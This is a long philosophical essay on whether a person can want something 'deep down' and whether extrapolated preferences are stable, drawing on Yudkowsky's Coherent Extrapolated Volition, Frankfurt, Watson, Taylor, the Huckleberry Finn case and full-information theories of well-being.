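# What a Person Wants to Be, Deep Down: Whether the Notion Is Coherent and Whether Extrapolated Preferences Are Stable

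## What it means to say a person wants something deep down

People often say that someone "really" wants a thing she doesn't ask for, or that deep down she wants to be a kind of person she shows no sign of becoming. They say that a smoker on her tenth cigarette of the day really wants to quit, or that a man who refuses his medicine must, at some level, want to get well. They mean that the person already has this desire, not just that quitting or getting well would be good for them. Philosophers have argued about whether such claims can be true, mostly while working on free will, well-being and reasons for action. Yudkowsky (2004) brought the question to writers on artificial intelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that a very powerful machine should act on what people would want under better conditions, instead of on what they ask for.

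In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this could help by telling Fred, handing him box B, opening both boxes to let him look, or quietly moving the diamond into box A. Handing him the empty box because he asked for it would not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B.

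Yudkowsky gives four reasons why it seems right to say that Fred wants box B. Box A will disappoint him, and box B would have pleased him. He will regret taking A, but he would never have regretted taking B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked A only because he thought it was that box. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

All four answers give the same result in Fred's original case, but they can differ in others. Suppose box A holds a convincing piece of glass, and Fred opens it, is delighted, and never finds out. He feels no disappointment or regret, yet he still lacks the diamond he wanted, and he would have picked box B if he had known. His feelings afterwards are at best a sign of whether he got what he wanted. The last two answers can also differ, because one describes what Fred wants now and the other describes what a changed Fred would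 choose. This doesn't matter when Fred only learns where the diamond is, since he still wants it. But suppose the fact he lacks is how the diamond was mined, and learning it would put him off diamonds for good. The present Fred wants the diamond, the informed Fred wants neither box, and it is no longer obvious whose preference to follow.

On the most widely held theory, a *desire* is a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a more careful version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. (Rival theories define desire by pleasure at the prospect, by the thing's seeming good, or by the way it keeps drawing one's attention.) The action-based definition suits Fred's case because it includes belief. He wants the diamond but goes to the wrong box because he is mistaken about where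 it is. His desire for the diamond is intrinsic, as far as the story tells us, meaning that he wants it for its own sake. His desire for box A is instrumental, meaning that he wants it as a means to the diamond, and it lapses once he learns that the box is empty.

Bernard Williams (1981) gives a similar example in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. We can describe the man as wanting to drink what is in this bottle, a desire that rests on a false belief, or as wanting gin, a desire that has nothing wrong with it but that drinking from this bottle won't satisfy. Neither description requires a hidden self with wants of its own. Similarly, when we say that Fred wants box B, we are only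 correcting his belief about how to get something he openly wants.

Even so, it is hard to say exactly what a person wants. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a woman called Nora wants a cup of tea, but she might protest that she hasn't got what she wanted if the tea is stale or full of arsenic, or if a robber brought it. Nobody lists such conditions in advance, so whoever hands Fred box B is guessing that it meets all his unstated conditions.

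Finding out what Fred wants by asking what a better-informed Fred would choose is an example of *extrapolation*, which means working out what a person would want if she were changed in some specified way. People do this all the time. In an example from the entry on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, a discussion site, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring him the lemonade because you suppose he would ask for it if he could see inside. Yudkowsky says the Fred who knows about box B is so close to the actual Fred that people skip the extrapolation and simply say that Fred wants box B.

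The specified set of changes is an *idealization procedure*. For Fred, the only change is learning a fact about a box. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, lists three directions of change: knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with some added self-control. Not every procedure extrapolates a person's wishes, however. Yudkowsky imagines one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the movement of its leaves. Anyone who proposes a procedure should explain why the resulting wishes are still those of the original person.

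### Wanting to be rid of a want

Sandra is addicted to heroin. She desperately wants another hit but wishes she didn't. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, reports that many people who consider her case intuitively think the craving is not part of her true self.

Sandra's case, unlike Fred's, doesn't depend on a mistaken belief. She can know everything there is to know about heroin and still crave it. She differs from Fred in having a *second-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. She has a first-order desire for heroin and a second-order desire not to have that desire. To say that deep down she wants to be free of the craving is to side with one of her desires against another, and correcting her beliefs about means won't settle which side to take.

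A higher-order desire isn't automatically what a person wants deep down. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, a man lying awake wants to yell at a drunken reveler in the street, but he also wants not to act on that desire, most likely because he doesn't want rocks thrown at his window. His second-order desire is then a desire for a means, just as Fred's desire for box A was. It would vanish if he learned that the reveler was harmless, so it isn't deep. Sandra's wish might be of the same sort (perhaps she is only afraid of arrest), or it might reflect much more of who she is. We can't tell which from the order of the desire, and Knobe makes clear in his title that he doesn't think the order is what matters.

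What a person wants deep down is not necessarily her most hidden desire. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder an acquaintance named Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky denies that killing Steve would count as helping Fred, and few people would disagree. Williams similarly cautions that an unconscious motive may explain why someone acts and yet bear only a symbolic relation to the act, in which case it gives her no reason to do it.

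### Wanting to be a different person

The man at the window may have a better motive than fear of rocks. Perhaps he wants to be civil and tolerant for its own sake, and holding back tonight is one way to do that. In that case his wish is about what kind of man he is, and the reveler just gives him a chance to act on it.

In Yudkowsky's second story about Steve, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but this is a rationalization for his hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and he hopes that one day he will hate nobody. If his hatred faded as he hopes, he would no longer want to kill Steve and would look back on his earlier self with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing.

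He also suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, Fred's later horror would look much like his regret over the empty box. The comparison holds only up to a point. Fred wants the diamond whether or not he knows where it is, so knowing only helps him choose better. But once he has lost his hatred, he judges by a standard that the change itself helped to give him, so his horror is to be expected. If Fred had instead hoped to become harder and succeeded, he might look back on his old scruples with equally sincere contempt. So a person's approval after a change can't by itself show that they wanted the change. Fred's attitudes before any change do support Yudkowsky's reading, because he already believes that hatred is no reason to kill and already hopes to be rid of it.

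A wish to be a different person also affects choices that seem unrelated to it. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if she were nicer.

### Determinacy, stability and authority

Someone who says that Fred wants, deep down, to be free of hatred might mean that some fact about Fred makes this true (determinacy), that he would still want it after reflecting on it or getting it (stability), or that the want gives him a reason to act (authority). A want can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another.

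*Determinacy* concerns whether there is a fact about what a person wants, even if nobody knows it. Nobody may know which box holds the diamond until the boxes are opened, but Fred still wants that box. *Indeterminacy* is the absence of any such fact. Arbital describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. To find out which topping she wants, one could offer her all three at once and see which she takes, measure which she enjoys most, or explain circular preferences to her and ask again. These methods might pick different toppings, and her answer to the last might depend on how one explained the problem. It is hard to see what about her would make one method the right one. She does want the pizza unpoisoned, so only some of her wants are indeterminate.

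The gap is bigger for Yudkowsky's Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky asks what Fred wants an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. Yet even today's Fred would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

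*Reflective stability* is the condition of a set of values that its holder would keep on reflecting about them. If *v* stands for a person's values, and *R(v)* for what a person with those values would value after reflecting, then *v* is stable when

*R(v) = v*

The LessWrong entry mentions someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give up the idea after a long discussion of how revenge affects civilizations over time. His values after reflection, *R(v)*, differ from his current values, *v*, so his current values are unstable. This result depends on what counts as reflection. If someone reflects only by repeating what he already thinks, his values will count as stable whatever they are. Writing *R* as a function also assumes that reflection from one starting point can have only one outcome, which may be false.

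The formula also does not cover cases where a person wants something but stops wanting it once she has it. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana if she got one but would complain indignantly if she didn't. This differs from ordinary thirst, which ends with drinking, because the drinker does not object to having had the drink.

*Authority* concerns reasons. Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if she could get there by deliberating from motives she already has. In a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his own motives would bring him to enlist. Williams thinks that the family's claim that Owen still has a reason to enlist is false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. He treats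 the case of a man who refuses his medicine differently. Those who tell this man that he has a reason to take it may believe that "really at some level he must want to be well", and if they are right, the reason is his own. So a claim about deep wants can turn an outsider's demand into a claim about the person's own motives. Such a claim can also be false, and people who want to get their way have an incentive to make it.

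Philosophers who believe in reasons independent of a person's motives reject Williams's account. But the three questions come apart whichever side is right:

- The man who wants revenge on the Capulets has a determinate want that isn't stable. There is no doubt about what he is after, and a long enough talk would end it.
- A want can be determinate and stable and still lack authority. The LessWrong entry imagines a pill that makes you want to kill people. Suppose it works so thoroughly that you would reflect at leisure and keep the wish. You haven't taken the pill, and what you would want after taking it gives you no reason to kill anyone today.
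- A want can have authority without being determinate in its details. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has a reason to go out and find one, even if no fact about her makes it the theatre that she wants and not a dinner with friends.
- A want can have authority without stability. If ten years of contemplation would cure Fred of his interest in jewels, he still has a reason to take box B this afternoon.

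A remark by Williams bears on how remote a change can be and still count. He says that an unknown fact gives someone a reason now only if its relevance to what she does is fairly close and immediate; otherwise, we can say only that she *would* have a reason if she knew. The location of the diamond easily meets this condition, but ten years of contemplation probably would not.

Even if a want gives Fred a reason, it doesn't necessarily entitle anyone else to act on it for him. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and much too fond of running other people's lives in order to help them. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the person helping him should accept his answer.

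## Deep wants as the wants a person stands behind

Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and she can't find out which of these desires is the deep one by learning more about heroin. On one view, she settles this herself by *endorsing* one of them, which means standing behind it and not merely having it. A person's deep wants, on this view, are the ones she endorses.

This view explains how someone can have a desire for something without wanting it in the usual sense. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) imagines a father who loves his son and feels a sudden desire to kill him. The desire horrifies him, and he does all he can to keep it from moving him. Frankfurt says that the father doesn't really want to kill his son and has no reason at all to do it, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. That seems right, but it is hard to accept if every desire gives a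 person some reason to act. The view also explains why Fred doesn't want, deep down, to murder Steve. Although Fred has a repressed desire to do it, he doesn't stand behind that desire.

The view also seems to give the person the last word on what she deeply wants. Owen Wingrave's family can't claim that he wants to be a soldier, because he endorses no desire to be one. It also doesn't matter where a desire came from. Aristotle thought people were responsible for their characters to the extent that they had helped to cause them. Frankfurt disagrees and says the test is whether someone now takes responsibility for an attitude. A woman who is kind only because her parents trained her can want to be kind as truly as a woman who trained herself.

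### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt first set out his account in 1971, in an essay on free will. He used *will* to mean the desire that moves a person to act, and he distinguished two ways of wanting to want something. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, while hoping that the craving never leads him to take any. He wants the desire but doesn't want it to be his will. (David Lewis later based a theory of value on desiring to desire.) Someone who wants a particular desire to move her to act has what Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*. She must already have that desire, because she can't side with a desire she lacks.

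Frankfurt compared three addicts who have the same physical addiction and can't resist the drug. The *unwilling addict* wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he always takes the drug. Both desires are literally his, yet he says that the craving moves him against his will. Frankfurt thinks this makes sense because the addict has sided with the other desire. So a man can act on his strongest desire for years and still not have the will he wants.

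The *wanton* addict may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, and may even have some desire to refrain, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt uses him to show that intelligence and inner conflict aren't enough for endorsement. An endorsement theorist must therefore say that the wanton has no deep wants, only stronger and weaker ones. Frankfurt also denied that a wanton is a person, which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call "a bit stipulative", but the point about deep wants doesn't depend on that.

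The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. He can't get rid of it any more than the other addicts can. Frankfurt concludes that he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he would have had the same will whatever he wanted his will to be. So a desire can be someone's own even if he couldn't have avoided it. Endorsement needn't be wise or moral, and Frankfurt allowed that people may form second-order volitions capriciously. On this view, a friend who insists that the willing addict wants, deep down, to be clean is mistaken, even if the addict would be much better off clean.

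### The regress

In 1975 Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. Adding it to a conflict between desires adds one more competing desire, without explaining why the person sides with it. Suppose Sandra wishes her craving gone only because her mother taught her to fear addicts, and she doesn't much care whether this wish or the craving wins. She has a second-order desire, but she is as indifferent to the outcome as the wanton is when his desires conflict.

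If a desire needs endorsement from a higher desire before it counts as hers, then the higher desire seems to need endorsement too:

- A first-order desire is her own only if a second-order desire endorses it.
- That second-order desire is her own only if a third-order desire endorses it.
- The third-order desire needs a fourth, and so on.

If the series of higher-order desires never ends, none of a person's desires is her own. If it ends, the last desire is her own even though no higher-order desire endorses it, and then it isn't clear why a first-order desire couldn't be her own in the same way.

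Frankfurt saw this problem in 1971. He said a person can identify with a desire so decisively that her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it just means she refuses to consider desires of a still higher order. And if her commitment is what matters, ranking her desires is unnecessary, because she could commit herself directly to a course of action.

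Watson thought that people mostly ask what is worth doing before they ask which of their desires should move them. His own proposal distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath places no value on the baby's death, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. A person's values, Watson said, are the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. If Sandra's wish to be rid of the craving comes from her values, it has a standing that the craving lacks. This stops the regress, because she can reject some of her values only by relying on others, and she can't step back from all of them at once and still have a point of view.

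Watson's proposal has difficulties too. It depends on what Sandra would say if she were calm and honest with herself, and she may be neither. Imagining her that way is already a small idealization. Watson also later conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best, such as going on a thrilling adventure, so what someone judges best isn't always what she stands behind.

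### Wholeheartedness

In his later reply to the regress, Frankfurt compares a person reviewing her desires to someone checking a sum. She could keep checking forever, but once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer, stopping isn't arbitrary. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether she needs that much confidence. Perhaps she can decide that no more checking is warranted while admitting that she may one day change her mind. That seems more realistic, since people commit to marriages and careers without being certain they will never have second thoughts.

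In Frankfurt's later account, a person is *wholehearted* when she acts on the desire she wants to act on and no higher-level desire opposes it. This answers Watson better than Frankfurt's 1971 account did, because it no longer needs a top desire with special authority, since no further question arises once nothing in her is in conflict. But Scanlon notes that over twenty-five years Frankfurt's interest shifted from what makes desires a person's own to an ideal of psychic health. Being undivided may be healthy without making a person's desires any more her own.

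Mere acceptance is also a weak test of what someone wants to be. Frankfurt says that people can accept their motives "in weary resignation" and still be identified with them. A timid woman who gave up years ago on becoming brave, and has made peace with her timidity, might still accept courage gladly if anyone could give it to her. Frankfurt's notion of *caring* is a better test. To care about something is to want to go on wanting it, and to be ready to revive the desire if it fades. Someone who flicks away a crumb is willing to act on that desire but wouldn't mind losing it. The timid woman may not mind losing her timidity, and if so, she doesn't care about being timid. So the endorsement view is most plausible if it says that a person's deep wants are the ones she cares about wholeheartedly.

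But someone could be wholehearted only because she has never looked any further. Bransen (2012), in *Becoming Oneself through Failure and Resolution*, discusses Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens trustingly served Lord Darlington, a German sympathizer, for years, and never told the housekeeper, Miss Kenton, that he loved her. Looking back, he comes to think that he may have failed to live his own life. Frankfurt could reply that Stevens was never wholehearted, because his love for Miss Kenton always conflicted with his service. But imagine a butler who has no such love. He cares about serving his lord, wants to go on caring, and feels no conflict, but he has never paid attention to what his lord's guests talk about at dinner. If he had, he would have given up his service in disgust.

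This butler meets Frankfurt's definition. Frankfurt calls the inner unity "purely structural" and says it might come about by blind chance, so it could presumably come about through a lack of curiosity. But then the butler's wants are deep partly because he avoided finding out about them. One could require that his confidence be correct, so that he would still care after looking. His deep wants would then depend on what he would care about if he were better informed, and his actual endorsement would no longer settle what they are. In a footnote, Frankfurt leaves open whether importance depends on what people would care about if they were properly acquainted with it, but says his account could accommodate that condition because the question would still be factual. The question would have a single answer only if there were one thing the informed butler would care about.

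The case is a weaker objection if the butler cared about serving a good man and believed his lord was one. He is then like Fred, who asked for the empty box, and correcting his belief changes nothing he endorses. The difficulty remains if he cared about serving this particular lord and would have stopped caring once he knew the lord better.

### Putting a concern into words

Charles Taylor argued in 1976 that Frankfurt had missed a distinction between two ways people evaluate their desires. Someone deciding whether to have lunch now or swim first is comparing two pleasures that conflict only because of her circumstances. Someone tempted to run from danger may refuse because running would be cowardly and she wants to be courageous. Changing her circumstances wouldn't remove this conflict, because being courageous partly consists in not giving in to cowardice. Taylor calls this second kind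 of judgment *strong evaluation*. It comes closer than Frankfurt's account to what people mean by wanting to be a certain kind of person, since it describes desires as belonging to better or worse ways of living.

Taylor also argued that putting such a concern into words partly shapes it. In his example, a man sees his struggle with overeating as one between dignity and degradation. Someone then persuades him that it is only a question of cholesterol and being able to climb stairs. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but Taylor thinks his desire for self-control has become a different desire, and his shame may go away altogether.

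Asking the overeater what he really wants may change what he wants, whereas opening Fred's box doesn't change what is in it. The overeater had a concern before anyone asked, but it may have been too vague for either description to be the right one. Once he accepts a description, it fits him better than it did before. A friend who questions him afterwards may get a clear answer, but can't conclude that his want was that clear all along. Anyone who tries to discover a person's deep wants by talking to her has this problem, because some of the words in her answers come from the questions.

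Taylor denied that people simply make up their deepest concerns. He took Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance. Sartre thought the young man had to make a choice that no reason could support. Taylor pointed out that if choice also created the two claims on him, the young man could end his dilemma at any time by declaring one of them void. He can't do that, so the claims must have mattered to him before he chose.

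For the same reason, Taylor held that a person's description of their concerns can be wrong, even though it partly shapes them. How anyone would discover the mistake is unclear. If the overeater's cholesterol turns out to be normal and he still feels ashamed after every slice of cake, that suggests he cared about something besides his health. But Taylor admitted that people can't always help feeling guilty about things they sincerely judge to be fine, so the shame might only be a habit.

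### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel guilty. Jim legally belongs to Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm, and now Jim is talking about stealing his own children if he can't buy them. Huck decides to paddle ashore and report him, and at once feels much better. Then Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell them the truth and can't. He says the man is white, and blames himself for being weak.

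Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, and points out that all of Huck's reasons favor reporting Jim. Huck has arguments about property and about what he owes Miss Watson, but only feelings against reporting him. Jim's words make him feel sick, and his nerve fails at the last moment.

This is awkward for the endorsement view, because Huck seems to have shown who he really was when he lied to the two men. He wanted his desire to report Jim to win, so by Frankfurt's 1971 test he helps Jim the way the unwilling addict takes the drug. Watson's test seems to give the same result, because the principles Huck would state in a calm moment are those of slave-owning Missouri.

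Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck's concern for Jim is a response to reasons, whereas Bennett takes it to be an unreasoning feeling. Huck has lived and talked with Jim on the raft, and everything he has seen indicates that Jim is a person like himself. Huck never draws that conclusion, but Arpaly thinks he is responding to Jim's personhood when he can't turn him in, and so deserves moral credit. James Montmarquet denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects Montmarquet's argument and sides with Bennett, who also thought the act praiseworthy. If Arpaly is right, someone's actions can express what she cares about even when she disowns them.

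But being moved by a concern can't be enough to make it deep, since the unwilling addict's craving moves him too. Nor does it help to say that sympathy is always deeper than principle. Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler treated the murder of the Jews as a painful duty and praised his men for carrying it out without losing their human feelings. He had attacks of nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician put down to a divided mind. If sympathy is always deeper, Himmler wanted deep down to spare the people he was murdering, and that is hard to believe. His sympathies were morally better than his principles, and so were Huck's, so moral goodness can't be what makes Huck's sympathy the deeper of the two. (Psychological studies of the "true self" suggest that people tend to identify it with whatever they consider good.)

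The endorsement theorist's best answer is that Huck's beliefs about right and wrong don't settle what he stands behind. As Frankfurt says, someone who knew exactly what morality required would still have to decide how much to care about it, and people can't choose what they love. Huck believes he ought to report Jim, but he is never wholehearted about it. Halfway to the shore he isn't sure whether he is glad he started. Afterwards he reckons he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and he stops trying to do right. He scolds himself for weakness, but unlike the unwilling addict, who wishes his craving away, he doesn't wish he liked Jim less. Later in the novel he decides he would rather go to hell than betray Jim, and by then he has plainly taken a side. Himmler stayed loyal to his principles and accepted the suffering this caused him. The endorsement theorist can therefore give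 different answers for Huck and Himmler without relying on which of them acted well.

The answer works better for the later Huck than for Huck on the raft, who is still divided. The endorsement theorist should probably say that Huck had no settled deep want when he lied to the two men, and that readers who see the real Huck in that moment do so partly because they know what he does later. The answer also weakens one of the view's attractions, that it makes the person the final authority on what they deeply want. If anyone had asked Huck, he would have said he was on the side of his conscience.

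Huck's loyalty may be more of a moral conviction than Bennett made it seem. Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience". Huck expects to feel bad whichever way he acts, which suggests that he already half believes betraying Jim is wrong. If so, he comes closer to endorsing his loyalty than Bennett allows. Arpaly has said that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly. That is fair, because one can imagine a boy who has Huck's feelings without his half-formed convictions.

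### Two ideals of oneself

Huck eventually takes a side, but some people can't. Bransen describes Fatima, a young Muslim woman who came to Western Europe as the child of an immigrant. She enjoys dancing at school parties, but she also wants her traditional father to have a good daughter. She sees her problem as not knowing what being true to herself would require, rather than having to choose between loyalty to him and loyalty to her friends. Bransen would compare her choice to one between buying a croissant and stealing it, not one between a croissant and cereal for breakfast, because what she does will help make her one kind of person or another.

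Frankfurt said in 1971 that someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires is in danger of having no second-order volition. If Fatima's conflict leaves her with none, the view implies that there is no fact about which of the two women she wants, deep down, to be.

It can still reveal a good deal about her. If she cares about her father, she wants to go on caring, so she would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to him and let her dance in peace. Wanting both things doesn't by itself make her ambivalent, since a person can love music, chess and her mother without inner conflict. Fatima is ambivalent only to the extent that becoming one kind of woman means rejecting the other. If she found a way to live that she could accept both as a daughter and as a friend, she could be wholehearted about it.

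She can't use the view to decide which ideal to keep if she has to give one up. Whichever one she commits herself to and comes to care about without reservation will be what she wants deep down. Bransen thinks people can fail to be themselves, but he rejects the idea of an inner blueprint that determines which choices are mistakes.

It also isn't obvious that she should try to end the conflict. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being, and denies that wholeheartedness is an ideal. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* also argues that the ideal of a harmonious self has a substantial drawback. Fatima could become more unified by ceasing to care about her father, but her life might be worse for it. Even if it is good for her to remain torn, she has no settled want about which woman to be. A friend who tells her that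 deep down she wants one of these lives is wrong as things stand, though he may be right about which would make her happier.

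## Deep wants as what a fully informed self would want

The butler who pays no attention to his lord's dinner guests wholeheartedly endorses a want that he would lose if he listened to them for a few evenings. If that want isn't deep, perhaps that is because a person's deep wants are the ones she would have if she knew enough. Philosophers call theories of this kind *full information* accounts. Most of their creators were trying to define well-being, or how well a person's life goes for her, but that subject overlaps with the subject of deep wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, thinks that when people say they didn't "really" want something, they mean that they wanted it only because they didn't know its true nature.

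The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one that people fully acquainted with both prefer, moral considerations aside. Henry Sidgwick then equated a person's good with what she would desire if she could perfectly foresee, both intellectually and emotionally, how getting it would turn out. In the 1970s and 1980s, Richard Brandt, David Lewis and Peter Railton each turned this idea into a definition, and their definitions can give different results for the same person.

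### Three definitions

Brandt noticed that many kinds of psychotherapy change what patients do partly by confronting them with facts, and he kept only that part. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" confronts a desire with relevant information, represented repeatedly, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. The process may not rely on anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could introduce someone else's values along with the facts. A desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this process or be produced by it. He applied the test to intrinsic desires, such as Fred's desire for the diamond.

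Sandra's craving for heroin probably passes Brandt's test, since going over the facts again may not change it. Brandt accepted results like this one, and counted desires as rational if they were learned so firmly in childhood that nothing extinguishes them. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family and his job would then have a rational desire to drink. He suggests that Brandt needed a third class, for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. Sandra's craving would fall into this class, but her wish to be rid of the craving might too. In that case, the test couldn't show which she wants deep down.

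Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), counts a thing as a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. To value a thing is to desire to desire it, and the ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining accurately and vividly what having the thing would be like, but not necessarily knowing every truth about it. This definition handles Sandra's case better than Brandt's does. If she vividly imagines life with the craving and life without it, she will presumably still want not to want heroin. Lewis's definition also excludes the wish of the man at the window to hold his tongue, if he has that wish only because he fears rocks.

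Railton's definition brings in a second version of the person. A person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he contemplated his present situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and free of mistakes in reasoning about means to ends. The three tests, applied to Sandra, look like this:

- **Brandt:** would Sandra want *x* for its own sake after cognitive psychotherapy?
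- **Lewis:** would Sandra want to want *x* if she were fully acquainted with it in imagination?
- **Railton:** would a fully informed and rational Sandra, looking at the actual Sandra's situation, want the actual Sandra to want *x*?

### Why the informed self gives advice

The informed Sandra and the actual Sandra need different things, which is a problem for the seemingly simpler test of asking what the informed Sandra wants for herself. In an example from a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up the session times, but her fully informed counterpart has no desire to look them up because she already knows them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a laborer with little education. To be fully informed, he would have to know the joy of proving complicated theorems, and he might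 then want to spend his days on mathematics, which tells us little about what would make the actual laborer's life good.

Railton avoids both problems by asking what the informed self wants the actual self to want. The informed film-goer can want her actual self to look up the times, and the informed mathematician can see that his actual self would get nothing from a book of theorems. The informed self becomes an *ideal advisor*, an imagined, fully informed version of the person that tells the actual person what they should want.

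The advisor needs a standard for turning her own preferences into advice, and Railton's definition doesn't supply one. Shemmer compares her to John, who wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often for John's own benefit. If an advisor wants leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self, she may have a perverse desire to see that person suffer. We could require her to be benevolent, but being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which is the notion Railton was trying to define. Shemmer proposes instead that an advisor may give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, perhaps because someone that person has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. In his example, a man's informed self has converted to a religion. The facts permitted the conversion but didn't require it, and the actual man may reasonably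 decline to convert.

A definition of deep wants, unlike a definition of well-being, can require the advisor to be benevolent without being circular. But the advisor would then be telling Sandra what is good for her by some standard other than her wants. Owen Wingrave's family could say they were doing the same when they told him to enlist.

### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

Railton, Brandt and Lewis are *subjectivists* about a person's good, meaning they think her attitudes make things good for her. In *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) asked why a subjectivist should care about the attitudes a person would have under improved conditions. Someone who wants to know the time from her watch will do better if she first changes the battery and has the mechanism cleaned. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time,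 any reading would be correct, and she would no longer have that reason to change the battery. Subjectivists seem to treat desires like a watch whose reading determines the time, so it is hard to see what improving Sandra's desires would achieve.

Enoch argued that subjectivists have a natural reason to count actual desires, but that doing so makes drinking the petrol good for Williams's thirsty man. Counting informed desires gives more plausible answers, but he thought this wasn't reason enough to accept a theory, since one could rig up many theories that do. Lewis had pointed out that people try to imagine an option fully when they are unsure of its value. Enoch replied that they do this because they think they are discovering values that don't depend on them. He conceded that a subjectivist who openly sets out to revise the ordinary idea of value is in a better position. Sobel remarks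 that this concession diminishes Enoch's conclusion, since many of the leading full information theorists offered their accounts with that aim.

Sobel's own answer begins with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester cleanses the taster's palate between flavors, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste. The test can be double-blind, since nobody needs to know beforehand which flavor ought to win. The precautions do track something independent of the taster's preferences, namely what each flavor is like to eat, but that isn't a fact about value. In the same way, Sobel says, we inform a person so that she can see what her options would be like. A desire that depends on a false picture of an option isn't, in a sense, a desire for that option as it is. If Sandra's friend longs to marry her high-school sweetheart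 but they are hopelessly incompatible, the marriage she wants isn't one they could have.

This is a good answer to Enoch's question as he posed it. It lets the subjectivist justify adding information without knowing which desires are correct. It also explains why informed desires needn't feel foreign. For example, few people would object to the idea that they might like butter pecan if they tried it. Enoch remained unconvinced, and his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returns to the fact that these theories privilege some of our responses over others.

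This answer helps much less with choices about what to become. The ice-cream taster's palate is roughly the same before and after the test, so "what it is like for her" has one meaning throughout. But a shy woman who wonders whether to become sociable can know, accurately, that a crowded party would be an ordeal for her as she is and a pleasure for the woman she might become. Sobel explains why she should have these facts, but not whose reaction to them should count. The taster also wanted a flavor she would enjoy all along, so she only learns from the test how to get it, just as Fred learns how to get his diamond when he learns about box B. The shy woman may have no settled aim that the facts could help her achieve. Sobel himself says that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast, and he was among the first to doubt that any idealization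 can.

### The same facts, put differently

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that people's reactions to the same facts depend on how those facts are represented. A case from Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates this, although Campbell uses it for another purpose. Jackie thinks her life is a great success, mainly because of her marriage. She doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in exactly this position and judges that woman's life very pitiable. Then she goes home and finds her husband and sister together. Campbell suggests that she may now judge her own life less harshly than the film character's, because she notices friendships and projects that she had undervalued.

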